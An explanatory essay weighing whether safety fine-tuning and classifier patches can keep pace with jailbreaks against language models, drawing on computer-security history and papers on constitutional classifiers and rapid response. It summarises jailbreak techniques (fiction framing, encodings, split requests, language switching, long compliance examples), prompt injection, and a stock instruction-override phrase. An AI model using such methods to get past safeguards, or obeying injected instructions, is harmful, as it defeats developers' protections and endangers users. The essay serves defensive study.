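# Can safety fine-tuning keep pace with jailbreaks, and what would security by design require?

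## How safety training works and what a jailbreak is

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write things that would help a person do serious harm. Developers therefore train them further, on examples or feedback, to refuse harmful requests. This training is called safety fine-tuning. Users look for jailbreaks, inputs that get past the refusals, and developers respond to each discovery with a patch, a change that stops the known attack. People who work on AI security disagree about whether this cycle of patching can keep up with new attacks as models become more capable. They also disagree about how far developers could replace it with security by design, which means building a system so that a whole class of attack is impossible or harmless.

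### From text prediction to refusal

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the next word well across a very large body of text. This stage does not separate permitted text from forbidden text, so a model that can continue a chemistry textbook has also learned the chemistry, including the hazardous parts.

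Fine-tuning comes second, and safety is one of its several aims. It can work by example or by reward. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) describes the first method, in which developers supply queries that violate the safety objective together with the response the model should give, and training makes such responses more probable. With reward, the model produces several answers to one request, people or a second model pick the better one, and training shifts the weights towards the preferred kind of answer. Usually the developer first fits a separate scoring model to the human choices, so that scoring can run automatically on far more answers than people could read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released that September, mentions crowd workers who do this kind of preference selection, along with adversarial testing.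 Unlike training on example refusals, reward can also penalise unnecessary ones, which lets the developer discourage over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests and the main drawback of stricter safeguards.

Both methods raise the probability of a refusal when the input resembles the inputs in the training data. They don't install a rule that checks each request against a list, and the knowledge needed to answer usually stays in the weights. How well the refusals extend to unfamiliar wordings has to be tested. Anthropic put single harmful requests to Fable 5.1 in 16 policy areas and seven languages, without its production classifiers and without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation). The response was harmless 94.67% of the time. In a typical failure, the model declined the explicit request and then gave closely related practical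 details. In longer conversations, reviewers saw it sometimes relax a limit it had already set. Anthropic grades this test strictly, so the roughly 5% of responses graded as failures overstates the danger. Still, the results look like those of a learned tendency, because a programmed rule would not fail by degrees in this way.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and finds an input that gets the model to give help the developer's safeguards should withhold. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in fiction or a claimed professional purpose, while others use another language or an encoding. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic paper, describes attackers who split a forbidden request into pieces and scattered them through harmless material, and others who had the model reply in coded language. Such attacks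 can also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% of a set of very hard science questions right under normal conditions, 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. A successful jailbreak may therefore leave the attacker with a noticeably worse model, though the gap between the two attacks suggests that a patient attacker could find one that does less damage.

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are reusable and work on most harmful requests in a domain. Each study sets its own threshold for calling a jailbreak universal. Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unguarded model's answer. They called a strategy that succeeded on more than five questions a "high-risk vulnerability". Their main result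 is that nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that succeeded on all eight questions, against the final system. Testers did find one high-risk vulnerability, which could count as universal if the threshold were most questions rather than all.

Arguments about thresholds have also become public. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 almost immediately after its release in June 2026, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he complains that the laboratories listen to reports but dispute their severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

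Anthropic and its partners have drafted a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is in cybersecurity. It scores how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. If the jailbreak adds nothing beyond existing tools, the scoring stops there. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the Log4Shell software flaw would therefore have been serious in December 2021, before anyone else could find the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar rating system in November 2026.

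In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model will process, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its own user. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish the two attacks by whose intent they defeat, which is the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection. Jailbreaks mostly yield dangerous content, while injections leak private data, delete files or send emails that the user never authorised. A developer can ban a customer who keeps attempting jailbreaks, but a ban would be pointless against an injection because the customer is the one under attack. That customer would gladly confirm or veto a suspicious action.

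Williams-King and colleagues also apply "prompt injection" to a user who overrides the developer's system prompt, which is a jailbreak under Nasr and colleagues' classification. The looser usage reflects a weakness that both attacks exploit: the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no strict boundary between them. This flaw has a long history in ordinary software.

### Where a patch can go

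A developer who learns of a jailbreak can edit the system prompt, change the model's weights, or add or retrain a safeguard classifier. A safeguard classifier is a separate model or probe that screens inputs, outputs or internal activity and blocks what it scores as harmful. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) divides mitigations more coarsely, into model-level and system-level. A system-level mitigation protects only the system that includes it.

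Editing the system prompt is the quickest and cheapest option because it needs no training run. With the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer chat product, Fable 5.1's rate of harmless responses rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, while its refusals of benign requests rose from 0% to 0.34%. The share of long test conversations about suicide and self-harm that it handled appropriately rose from 60% to 94%. When the earlier Fable 5 showed regressions on that subject, Anthropic largely dealt with them by updating the system prompt and left changes to the model's training for future releases. But a business that builds its own product on the model writes its own system prompt and may leave out the protective text. The system prompt is also part of the same stream of text as the user's messages, so a clever user can try to talk the model out of following it.

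Retraining the weights takes longest. The developer has to assemble new data, run the training and test the whole model again, because retraining can change behaviour unrelated to the attack. Safety behaviour does change between releases. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 gave harmless responses 96.94% of the time, about two points more often than its successor. But a patch in the weights requires no extra computation per query and is present in every copy of the retrained model.

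A classifier falls between the two in speed, and the best-documented patch of 2026 was a classifier. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. By 30 June, when the government lifted the controls, the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The patch took at most eighteen days, under unusual pressure. The 99% figure covers only that technique, and the new classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the old one.

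Classifiers also cost money on every query, though much less than they used to. Cunningham and colleagues report that the first published version of Anthropic's system added 23% to computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic. In their redesign, a probe (a small calculation on the main model's internal activity) checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the redesigned system would have refused 0.05% of queries. It needed 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation, which they had rebuilt for comparison.

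These small percentages come from systems with a narrow target. Developers choose which requests to block, and Anthropic deliberately blocks some that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. For Fable 5 the margin was wide. At launch, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and almost every biology question went to a less capable model. To narrow the biology classifier, Anthropic rewrote its rules in detail, consulted experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that harmful requests still triggered it. Two months after launch, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that about 85% fewer biology requests were being diverted, though professional work in fields such as virology was still blocked. Over-refusal is thus partly a result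 of releasing safeguards quickly, because a developer can put out a crude, wide block almost immediately but needs weeks to build a precise one.

Anthropic offers Fable's underlying model under the name Mythos, with looser safeguards, to organisations it has vetted for security or biomedical work. It continued this arrangement in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Since the weights are identical, Fable's extra protection must lie outside them.

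### Measuring how well an attack works

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the model to produce the forbidden behaviour. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as an attempt. In a static attack, the tester chooses an input in advance, typically a prompt from a published collection, and uses it unchanged against every defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the defence and keeps changing the input until something works or the budget runs out.

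Suppose a developer tests a filter on 200 known jailbreak prompts and two get through, an attack success rate of 1%. An attacker who wants one specific answer then tries 300 rewordings, each with an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that all of them fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the attacker gets the answer about 95% of the time. The filter is the same, but the 95% is the success rate of a whole search rather than a single prompt. Real rewordings are not independent, which can lower or raise the attacker's chances. A filter that catches one rewording for a good reason may catch them all, but an attacker who can see which attempts came closest will do better than one who tries blindly.

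Nasr and colleagues measured gaps of about this size. They attacked 12 published defences with an automated search that proposes inputs, scores the results and revises the most promising inputs. Two defences that rely on careful prompting had let through as little as 1% of the static attacks in a standard test of prompt injection, but the search beat both more than 95% of the time. Against a model fine-tuned to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The search beat one detector 71% of the time, which was among the better results for a defence. On a selected subset of scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a public competition collectively broke every one. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power, and most of the defences were research proposals that they tested one at a time. The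 results are strong evidence against trusting static scores, but much weaker evidence about how long a commercial system with several safeguards would resist attack.

An attacker's options also depend on their access to the model. Someone with text-only access sees only what the model writes. Someone who can see output scores, the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words, can tell whether a failed attempt was close. With the full weights, an attacker can compute which changes to the input would help most. Even text-only access can leak a little information. For example, Anthropic notifies users, including attackers, when it blocks their requests to Fable 5. In the company's internal test, which accounts for this, an automated attacker gets 400 calls to the guarded model, learns when a safeguard has blocked it, and can rewind the conversation to try another route.

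Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain, are the extreme case. An attacker can run the model without the system prompt or the classifier, leaving only the refusals trained into the weights, and can then try to remove those by retraining.

Williams-King and colleagues argue that patching cannot win because jailbreaks take few resources to make and defences take many, so attackers "will continue to win this game" until defences rest on better principles. They want models "architected for security from the beginning", though a person could accept their pessimism about patches and still doubt that such a model can be built. Anthropic grants that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible and relies on defence in depth, several safeguards that an attacker must all get past, with the aim of finding and fixing major jailbreaks before malicious actors can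 use them. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether a patch for one jailbreak also stops variants that nobody has tried yet, whether finding new jailbreaks is becoming harder faster than fixing them is becoming easier, and whether any design can rule out a class of attack and leave a model that people still want to use. The rest is a judgement about how many successful attacks, and how much over-refusal, are tolerable when the worst misuse could be catastrophic.

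## The case against patching, drawn from computer security

In a January 2025 paper, Williams-King, Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues base their pessimism about patching on the history of ordinary software. The paper draws six comparisons between AI safety and computer security, three of which bear on jailbreaks: memory corruption, zero-day exploits and the routing of internet traffic.

### Three comparisons with insecure software

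A program written in C stores the data it receives close to the information that controls its execution. Suppose the programmer reserves room for 100 characters and forgets to check the length of the input. A user can send 150, and the extra 50 overwrite whatever is stored next to the reserved space. If that is the address of the next instruction, an attacker can substitute another address and take over the machine. This is a buffer overflow, the best-known kind of memory-safety error. The attack works because data and commands share one memory and the program fails to keep them separate.

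A language model has the same weakness, because its inputs are also its commands. According to the group, one short phrase telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions defeated system prompts on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. Their sources for the dates are a website about internet memes and a news report, so the exact span may be off. OpenAI then trained its models to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, but jailbreaks continued to exploit the confusion between inputs and commands. Williams-King and colleagues conclude that a defender can't win an arms race under these conditions and should build a different environment.

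Their second comparison concerns cost. Professional code contains about 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines, by an estimate they cite. An attacker may need only one for a zero-day exploit, an attack that the defender has never seen and so has had no days to prepare for. NASA spent about $30 million a year, or $75 per line, on a 400,000-line program to get down to 0.01 bugs per 1,000 lines. That is roughly four bugs in the whole program, where ordinary practice would leave 6,000 to 20,000. Jailbreaks are cheaper to make than software exploits because they are only text. Bloggers kept lists of working ones, and a second, smaller model can generate variations automatically. To stay ahead, the defender has to change the relative costs, usually by investing heavily in new techniques before the attacks arrive.

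Internet routing is an example of security that came too late. Network operators tell one another which addresses they can reach, and traffic takes the shortest advertised route. The protocol they use can't authenticate these announcements, so a network can advertise a short route to addresses it doesn't own, and such errors have sent domestic American traffic through China. Replacing the protocol would now cost so much that the practical option is to build a secure layer on top. Safety fine-tuning also comes late, after the model has gained its abilities in pretraining, and the model can act on many more inputs than any set of fine-tuning examples covers.

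The group illustrates the gap with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It refused to say which tools a person needs to break into a car when they asked in English and again when they asked in Japanese. When they added a sentence to the Japanese prompt asking for the reply in English, it listed tools. They suggest that OpenAI's safety data contained examples in each language but none that combined the two. They had not seen that data, so this is a guess, and they report only one exchange. Their translation is also loose, because the Japanese asks about damaging a car rather than breaking into one. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two Japanese prompts, which differ only in the sentence about the language of the reply.

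In that exchange, the user was entitled to choose the language of the reply, and the model correctly read the sentence as an instruction rather than data. A perfect boundary between the developer's text and the user's would have made no difference. The lack of such a boundary explains prompt injections and cases where users persuade a model to ignore its system prompt. Many other jailbreaks come from thin coverage in safety training, and the routing comparison is more useful for those.

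### The prediction

From these comparisons, Williams-King and colleagues predict that attackers "will continue to win" until more principled defences "can be created". Later in the paper, they change "can be created" to "are used". The first version would stop applying once there was a convincing laboratory prototype, while the second would apply until developers put such a defence into their products. The second is easier to check because attackers face products.

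They define neither "win" nor "principled". Their examples of principled work are designs with quantitative safety guarantees, methods that estimate an upper bound on the probability of harm, and proofs that simple code can verify. A classifier trained on examples of attacks offers none of these, so a test of the prediction should count it as a patch, however well it performs. Without a rule like this, anyone could relabel a successful patch as principled after the fact, and nothing could refute the prediction.

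Attackers can fairly be said to win if people with modest means keep finding universal jailbreaks, and each costs less to find than to fix. The prediction that they will win fails if a developer that relies on fine-tuning, classifiers and quick repairs keeps universal jailbreaks too expensive for nearly all attackers through several rounds of attack, while nobody has deployed a defence with guarantees.

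The group concedes that developers could retrofit safety the way engineers secured parts of the internet, by adding a protective layer over an insecure base. This weakens the routing comparison, since a classifier wrapped around a model resembles such a layer. However, the internet's protective layers rely on cryptography, while a classifier is another trained model that makes mistakes.

### Penetrate and patch

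The argument is much older than language models. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, trace the American military's concern with computer security to the 1960s, when time-sharing systems first let many people use one machine at once. The Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share a computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported on behalf of an expert panel that no available system could do this safely, because the designers had planned for accidents but not for malicious users.

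Authorised attackers called tiger teams, the forerunners of today's red teams, had already tried to break into several systems, and every attempt the panel knew of had succeeded. The panel still considered tiger teams a poor test of security, because other flaws may remain after the manufacturer repairs the ones a team used, and a team's failure to get in doesn't show whether the system is secure. The panel saw little chance of making a system secure by retrofit.

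Roger Schell, the Air Force officer who managed the study, took part in several of these break-ins. In *Computer Security* (1979), he recalls that his teams worked as ordinary users with limited access and found serious weaknesses in every system within hours or days. On an IBM machine that held confidential procurement data, they asked for the password file by name and the computer printed it. After an earlier break-in, an intelligence organisation put substantial effort into repairing an operating system called GCOS, but the team easily got round the repairs.

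Multics was a harder target, because its designers had made security a primary goal from the start, in 1965. Schell thought its security design was the best his team had seen. Multics checked whether a user was entitled to make a request and then carried it out, but the user could alter the request between the two steps. This flaw let in the team, which then hid a bypass of fewer than ten instructions among the 100,000 in the master copy held by the manufacturer, Honeywell. Honeywell could not find the bypass, even knowing how it worked, and distributed it to customers. The team also deleted its own traces from the audit record. Honeywell then built a new Multics computer that corrected every implementation flaw the team had reported, but the team broke into it through a flaw that the corrections had introduced.

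Schell called this cycle the "penetrate and patch treadmill" and gave several reasons why it fails to make systems secure. New attackers tend to find holes that earlier teams missed. Holes come from human oversight in a difficult design problem, so the repairs are likely to contain oversights too. Even junior professionals succeed when assigned to break in, and attackers can perfect a method on a similar machine before approaching the real target. Above all, the designer has to find every hole because an attacker needs only one.

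He wanted a security kernel instead, a set of perhaps ten to twenty small routines that every program must go through to reach stored information. Engineers would derive the routines from a mathematical model of the access rules. The system would be secure as long as the kernel was correct, even if other parts contained bugs or planted bypasses. The Air Force ordered the work stopped in August 1976.

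Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, reprinted their 1974 evaluation of Multics and judged that commercial systems had since become less secure. Later projects had shown that security kernels could work in practice, but the main vendors had largely ignored them. Vendors said customers would not pay for high assurance, while customers said nobody had offered it. Customers instead got a collection of ineffective measures marketed under names such as "defense in depth", the term AI developers now use for their own layers of safeguards.

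The industry nonetheless grew enormously on patched systems. Schell had anticipated part of the reason. A business can turn to the law after a break-in, but the armed forces have to prevent the loss, since "we cannot sue the KGB". The right standard for a jailbreak depends on what it unlocks. A developer can tolerate an occasional rude or mildly illegal answer and fix the fault later. Help with a biological weapon is much closer to the military's case, because the fix would come after the damage.

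### Memory safety

Anderson's report also contains the first known description of a memory-safety vulnerability, according to *Secure by Design* (2024), a Google paper. Multics largely avoided the problem. Karger and Schell credit its programming language, PL/I, in which every text string has a stated maximum length and the compiled program cuts off anything longer. The hardware also prevented data from being run as instructions. They judge that buffer overflows are very hard to produce in PL/I and very hard to avoid in C. Most later operating systems were written in C or its descendant C++.

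About thirty years of attack and repair followed. *SoK* (2013), a survey by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, describes the sequence. Manufacturers made data memory non-executable, so that an attacker could no longer send in a program and have the machine run it. Attackers responded by combining fragments of code that were already in memory. Systems then began to place code at random addresses, and attackers used other bugs to leak the addresses. By 2013 attackers could defeat every protection in general use, and hackers had broken into Google's Chrome browser four times in the previous year's contests. Researchers had proposed stricter defences, but most slowed programs down or broke existing ones, and vendors left them out. The obvious cure was to rewrite the software in languages that rule out memory errors, but Szekeres and colleagues called that "unrealistic", given billions of lines of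 existing code and the low-level control that operating systems need.

They were right that nobody would rewrite it all, but around 2019 the team behind Android, Google's phone operating system, began writing new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone. Rust, which replaces C and C++ for low-level work, has a compiler that rejects programs containing memory errors, except in code the programmer has marked as unsafe. According to Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), memory errors accounted for 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. The number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 (The Hacker News, 2025) to a projected 36 in 2024.

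The drop was that large, even with most of the code still unsafe, because people find and fix vulnerabilities over time, so those that remain are concentrated in new or recently changed code. If vulnerabilities decay exponentially with an average lifetime of λ years, the share remaining after t years is e^(−t/λ). With λ at 2.5 years, the value Google used in a simulation, five-year-old code retains e^(−2), or about 14%, of its original vulnerabilities, which is 7.4 times fewer than in new code. Figures from a wider study of open-source software give a slower decay, 3.4 times over the same five years. At either rate, once programmers stop adding much unsafe code, the total number of vulnerabilities falls even if nobody rewrites the old code.

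Android's history also offers some support for patching, since its old C++ became safer because people kept repairing it. Penetrate and patch works, slowly, on a program that otherwise stays the same, but fails when programmers add flaws faster than they remove them. Language models are closer to new code, because each retraining can disturb repairs made in the weights, and Fable's rate of harmless responses slipped from one version to the next. A classifier that a developer keeps and improves across several models might mature as old code does.

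The most recent Android figures, from *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, November 2025), put memory errors below 20% of vulnerabilities for the first time. The team had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, which was caught before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million historically for C and C++. The comparison favours Rust somewhat because its code is newer and people have had less time to find the bugs. But even if five more remained undiscovered, the density would be 1.2 per million lines, more than 800 times lower than for C and C++.

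Using Rust did not slow the programmers down either. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and the team had to withdraw medium-sized and large ones about a quarter as often. Over-refusal has no real counterpart here, because a phone is just as useful when its software is written in Rust. Google also kept its other defences. Android's memory allocator surrounds large blocks with inaccessible pages, so on most devices the one Rust bug, an overflow, would have caused a crash instead of a takeover. Over 80% of the remaining vulnerabilities are of kinds that memory safety does not address.

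### Design principles from 1975

Multics also produced the best-known list of rules for building secure systems. In 1974, Jerome Saltzer drew five rules from his experience with it, and a year later he and Michael Schroeder expanded the list (*Security Design Principles*, 2012). In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), they conceded that nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, but offered eight principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. Four of these matter most for language models.

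Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the powers the job requires. A company's billing assistant doesn't need knowledge of virology, but if the company builds it on a general-purpose model, it will have that knowledge, and a jailbreak may extract it. Anthropic's vetting of Mythos customers applies the principle to people but not to the model, which has the same weights as Fable.

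Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, which requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. An operating system can do this because files are separate objects and every request for one can go through the same check. The knowledge in a model's weights is not divided into separate objects with owners, and an attacker could imitate any label that marks text as coming from the developer, the user or a web page. A classifier that reads every exchange does provide complete mediation in one sense, but it estimates whether the text is dangerous instead of looking up whether the requester has permission.

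The principle of fail-safe defaults is to deny access unless specified conditions are met. Saltzer and Schroeder favor it because a mistake in a system built on permissions tends to shut out a legitimate user, who complains, while a mistake in a system built on exclusions tends to let in someone it should have stopped, perhaps without anyone noticing. Safety fine-tuning works by exclusion, because the model answers unless the request resembles something it learned to refuse. Its errors differ in the same way, since users notice over-refusals but a jailbreak may go undetected. Anthropic's wide block on biology questions at the launch of Fable 5 came close to denial by default in one subject. A general assistant could hardly work that way in every subject, since nobody can list in advance all the requests it ought to grant.

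Economy of mechanism means keeping the protective parts of a system small and simple. Ordinary use never exercises the improper routes into a system, so errors there stay hidden until someone inspects the design line by line, which is practical only if the design is small. The privileged core of Multics was about 628 kilobytes in 1973, which people considered very large at the time. Nobody can inspect billions of learned weights this way. A safeguard classifier is smaller than the model it protects, but its weights are also learned and can't be inspected line by line either.

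Saltzer and Schroeder thought their principles were most useful as warnings rather than as absolute rules. A violation shows the designer where to look for trouble. Ordinary software has violated the principles for decades. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege had become standard practice while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". If a language model violates many of the principles, that is therefore a reason to expect repeated failures, but it can't show how much harm they will do.

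Saltzer and Schroeder borrowed the idea of a work factor, with some reluctance, from physical security. It compares the effort needed to get past a mechanism with the attacker's resources. A four-letter password has 26⁴, or 456,976, possible values. That may be enough against a person typing guesses at a terminal, but a machine that tries a million a second needs less than half a second. The calculation doesn't work when the attacker gets in by finding a mistake in the design, because nobody can reliably estimate how long the search will take. Most jailbreaks exploit such mistakes. A developer who wants to show that jailbreaking has become difficult therefore has to rely on how long testers took to find a jailbreak, or on their failure to find any.

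Schell distrusted that kind of evidence. He thought the danger would be greater once people could plausibly call a computer secure because tiger teams had failed to break in. Cunningham and colleagues report that no tester found a universal jailbreak against their final system, which is evidence about the work factor for people with those skills and that much time. This is useful, and more than the Air Force had in 1972, but it doesn't rule out a hole that a different team would find.

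### Where the comparison strains

A programmer who adds a missing length check closes that path for every possible input, whereas fine-tuning against a jailbreak only makes refusal more probable. Comparing fine-tuning to a software patch therefore overstates its reliability. The comparison may also understate its reach, because a length check protects one spot in one program, while a trained refusal or a classifier can sometimes catch attacks that its makers never saw. Image recognition is a discouraging precedent. Williams-King and colleagues count some 9,000 papers on adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool a classifier, without a satisfactory lasting defence, though the attackers there usually had full access to the weights.

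The remedy may not transfer either, because harmful help has no exact definition like the one that lets a compiler enforce memory safety. The same page of virology can help a vaccine researcher or a poisoner, depending on what the reader intends. Williams-King and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems people would most like to prove about AI systems involve quantities that are difficult to formalise, including human intentions. Prompt injection is closer to the software case, because ordinary code around the model can track which text came from the user and which came from a third party. But nobody has yet described an equivalent of Rust for preventing jailbreaks.

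A single software hole often gives an attacker control of the whole machine, whereas a jailbreak produces answers one at a time, often from a model the attack has made less capable. Someone who wants help with a long and dangerous project has to keep the jailbreak working through many exchanges. Schell's rule that the enemy needs only one hole therefore applies fully only to jailbreaks that are reusable and leave the model nearly as capable as before.

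The largest difference is that a hosted model runs on its developer's own computers. A software company in the 1990s could publish a fix, but its customers had to install it, and many took a long time. Even now Android has a 90-day patch window. The developer of a hosted model can change the system prompt or a classifier for everyone at once, as Anthropic did with its June 2026 classifier for Fable 5. Finding and testing the fix still takes time, but once it is released, attackers can't spend months exploiting customers who haven't updated.

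Hosting also limits what an attacker can do in private. The Multics team perfected its methods on an Air Force laboratory's machine before attacking the one at MIT, so a monitor at MIT would have had only one odd event to detect. Someone attacking a hosted model generally has to experiment on the model itself, and each failed attempt leaves a record. The Multics team could erase its tracks because the audit record was inside the system it had taken over, whereas a jailbreak changes what the model writes without giving access to the developer's logs. The developer can study those logs, ban the account and train a defence on the attempts.

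This advantage has limits. An attacker can spread attempts over many accounts or rehearse on a different model whose weights are public, and Williams-King and colleagues point to attacks that carried over between a wide range of models. A record is also less useful when the first successful attack is the catastrophe. Saltzer and Schroeder describe recording a compromise instead of preventing it. Their example is a military plan, which its owners can replace once they know the enemy has read it, but nobody can replace dangerous biological knowledge after a jailbreak has released it.

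For open-weight models, the comparison with old software understates the problem. The developer sees none of the jailbreak attempts and can't change the copies that people have already downloaded. A software company in the 1990s could count on most customers wanting its fix, but a person who runs an open-weight model to misuse it has every reason to keep the vulnerable version.

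## The case for fast patching behind several layers of defence

A developer that hosts its own model can watch attacks as they happen and change its defences for every user at once. People who believe patching can work base their case on this advantage. They accept that attackers will keep finding jailbreaks, but aim to make reliable ones hard to find, notice when they are used, and patch them before they cause serious harm.

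The most dangerous attackers need a jailbreak that works reliably. *Constitutional Classifiers*, an Anthropic paper (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), considers a person without scientific training who wants to make a weapon. That person can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, and the work takes many steps, each with its own questions, so a jailbreak that works only now and then is of little use to them. As an illustration, the paper assumes that the attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. If a project had ten steps and every one required a detailed answer, the chance of getting them all would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The real figure would be higher, because attackers can try again or fill a gap from a textbook. The argument is also weaker for a trained chemist who is stuck on a single step.

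Layers are supposed to make reliable jailbreaks rare. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists six points where a defence can act: training the model, screening the input, rewriting the input, intervening while the model generates its answer, revising the answer, and screening the finished exchange. If three independent layers each missed one attack in ten, one attack in a thousand would get past all three. If all three missed the same attacks, one in ten would still get through.

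Sharma and colleagues measured how much each layer added by replaying a sample of their testers' prompts. A model without safety training gave a harmful answer to 16% of them, and one with it to 14%. Adding a classifier on the input reduced the rate to 2%, and a second one on the output reduced it to 0.5%. Even the unprotected model's rate was low, probably because testers had often changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the safeguards. The prompts were also fixed, so this was a static attack. Safety fine-tuning stopped only about one in eight of the prompts that worked on the unprotected model, while the classifiers stopped nearly all the rest. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that major laboratories have converged on defence in depth, and results like these help explain why.

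### Rapid response

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers stop looking for a defence that resists every attack. Attackers had publicly broken even the best published defences, some within hours of release. The group asked how much a developer could learn from a single successful attack.

The method starts when the developer finds one working jailbreak in its records. A second language model summarises the strategy behind the jailbreak and writes about 1,000 similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests. The developer then fine-tunes an input classifier on these variants and on harmless queries, and sets the blocking threshold so that the classifier blocks about as many harmless queries as before. The variants are meant to teach the classifier to recognise the whole family of attacks instead of one wording.

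The experiment covered six families of jailbreak. In two, another model rewrote the request repeatedly or led the conversation towards it in small steps. The other four put the request inside a writing or programming task, encoded it, filled a long prompt with examples of compliance, or asked the model to attach a warning instead of refusing. Each family had an altered version that the defence never received as an example. For instance, the encoding attack used two codes in training and a third in the test. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, all behind the same open-weight input classifier.

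Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using the variants: fine-tuning the classifier, applying text-matching rules, training a simple statistical classifier, adding similar past attacks to the classifier's prompt, and adding protective text to the user's prompt. Fine-tuning worked best. With one example from each family, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the same attacks and by 93.6% on the altered ones. Refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly.

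The variants accounted for much of this. The success rate across both tests was 12% when the group fine-tuned the classifier on the single examples alone, and about 1.3% with 1,000 variants per family. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, but less consistently.

These results are impressive for a defence that learns from one example, but the researchers chose the altered attacks in advance. Nobody studied the retrained classifier to look for a way round it, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the method might design attacks to exploit it. Their test shows that a patch can block attacks similar to the one it learned from, but not how different an attack must be to get through.

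The method also depends on detecting successful jailbreaks. A thorough check may be too slow or expensive to run while the model is writing, so Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a jailbroken answer after the user has received it. The experiment gave the defence confirmed examples of successful attacks, so it did not test whether a monitor could find them among millions of ordinary conversations. Attacks that disguise the answer are probably the hardest to find this way. The group hopes that bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, will uncover many jailbreaks before malicious users do.

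Even with perfect detection, rapid response cannot stop the first successful jailbreak. The group says that rapid response alone may be inadequate where a single answer could do great harm, and that it suits cases where each failure is minor or the attacker needs a long series of exchanges. For the worst misuse, a developer therefore needs another layer that makes the first success rare.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

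Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the most thoroughly documented attempt at such a layer. The constitution is a list of plain-language rules defining permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and restricted content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes questions and answers covering both kinds. Other software translates them, paraphrases them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model also invents new attacks. The classifiers train on all of this and on harmless material from contractors. The design also makes later patches quicker, because the developer can cover a new threat by editing the rules and generating new data.

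The first generation had two classifiers. One checked the user's input. The other estimated the probability that the full answer would be harmful, and updated that estimate after each token (a word or part of a word) the model produced. If the estimate crossed a threshold, the system stopped the answer. Users could therefore read harmless answers as they appeared, without waiting for a final check.

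Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined as one that got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Nine reports succeeded on more than six questions, but the group thinks many of those answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because they scored well for being very long or because the tester had softened the question.

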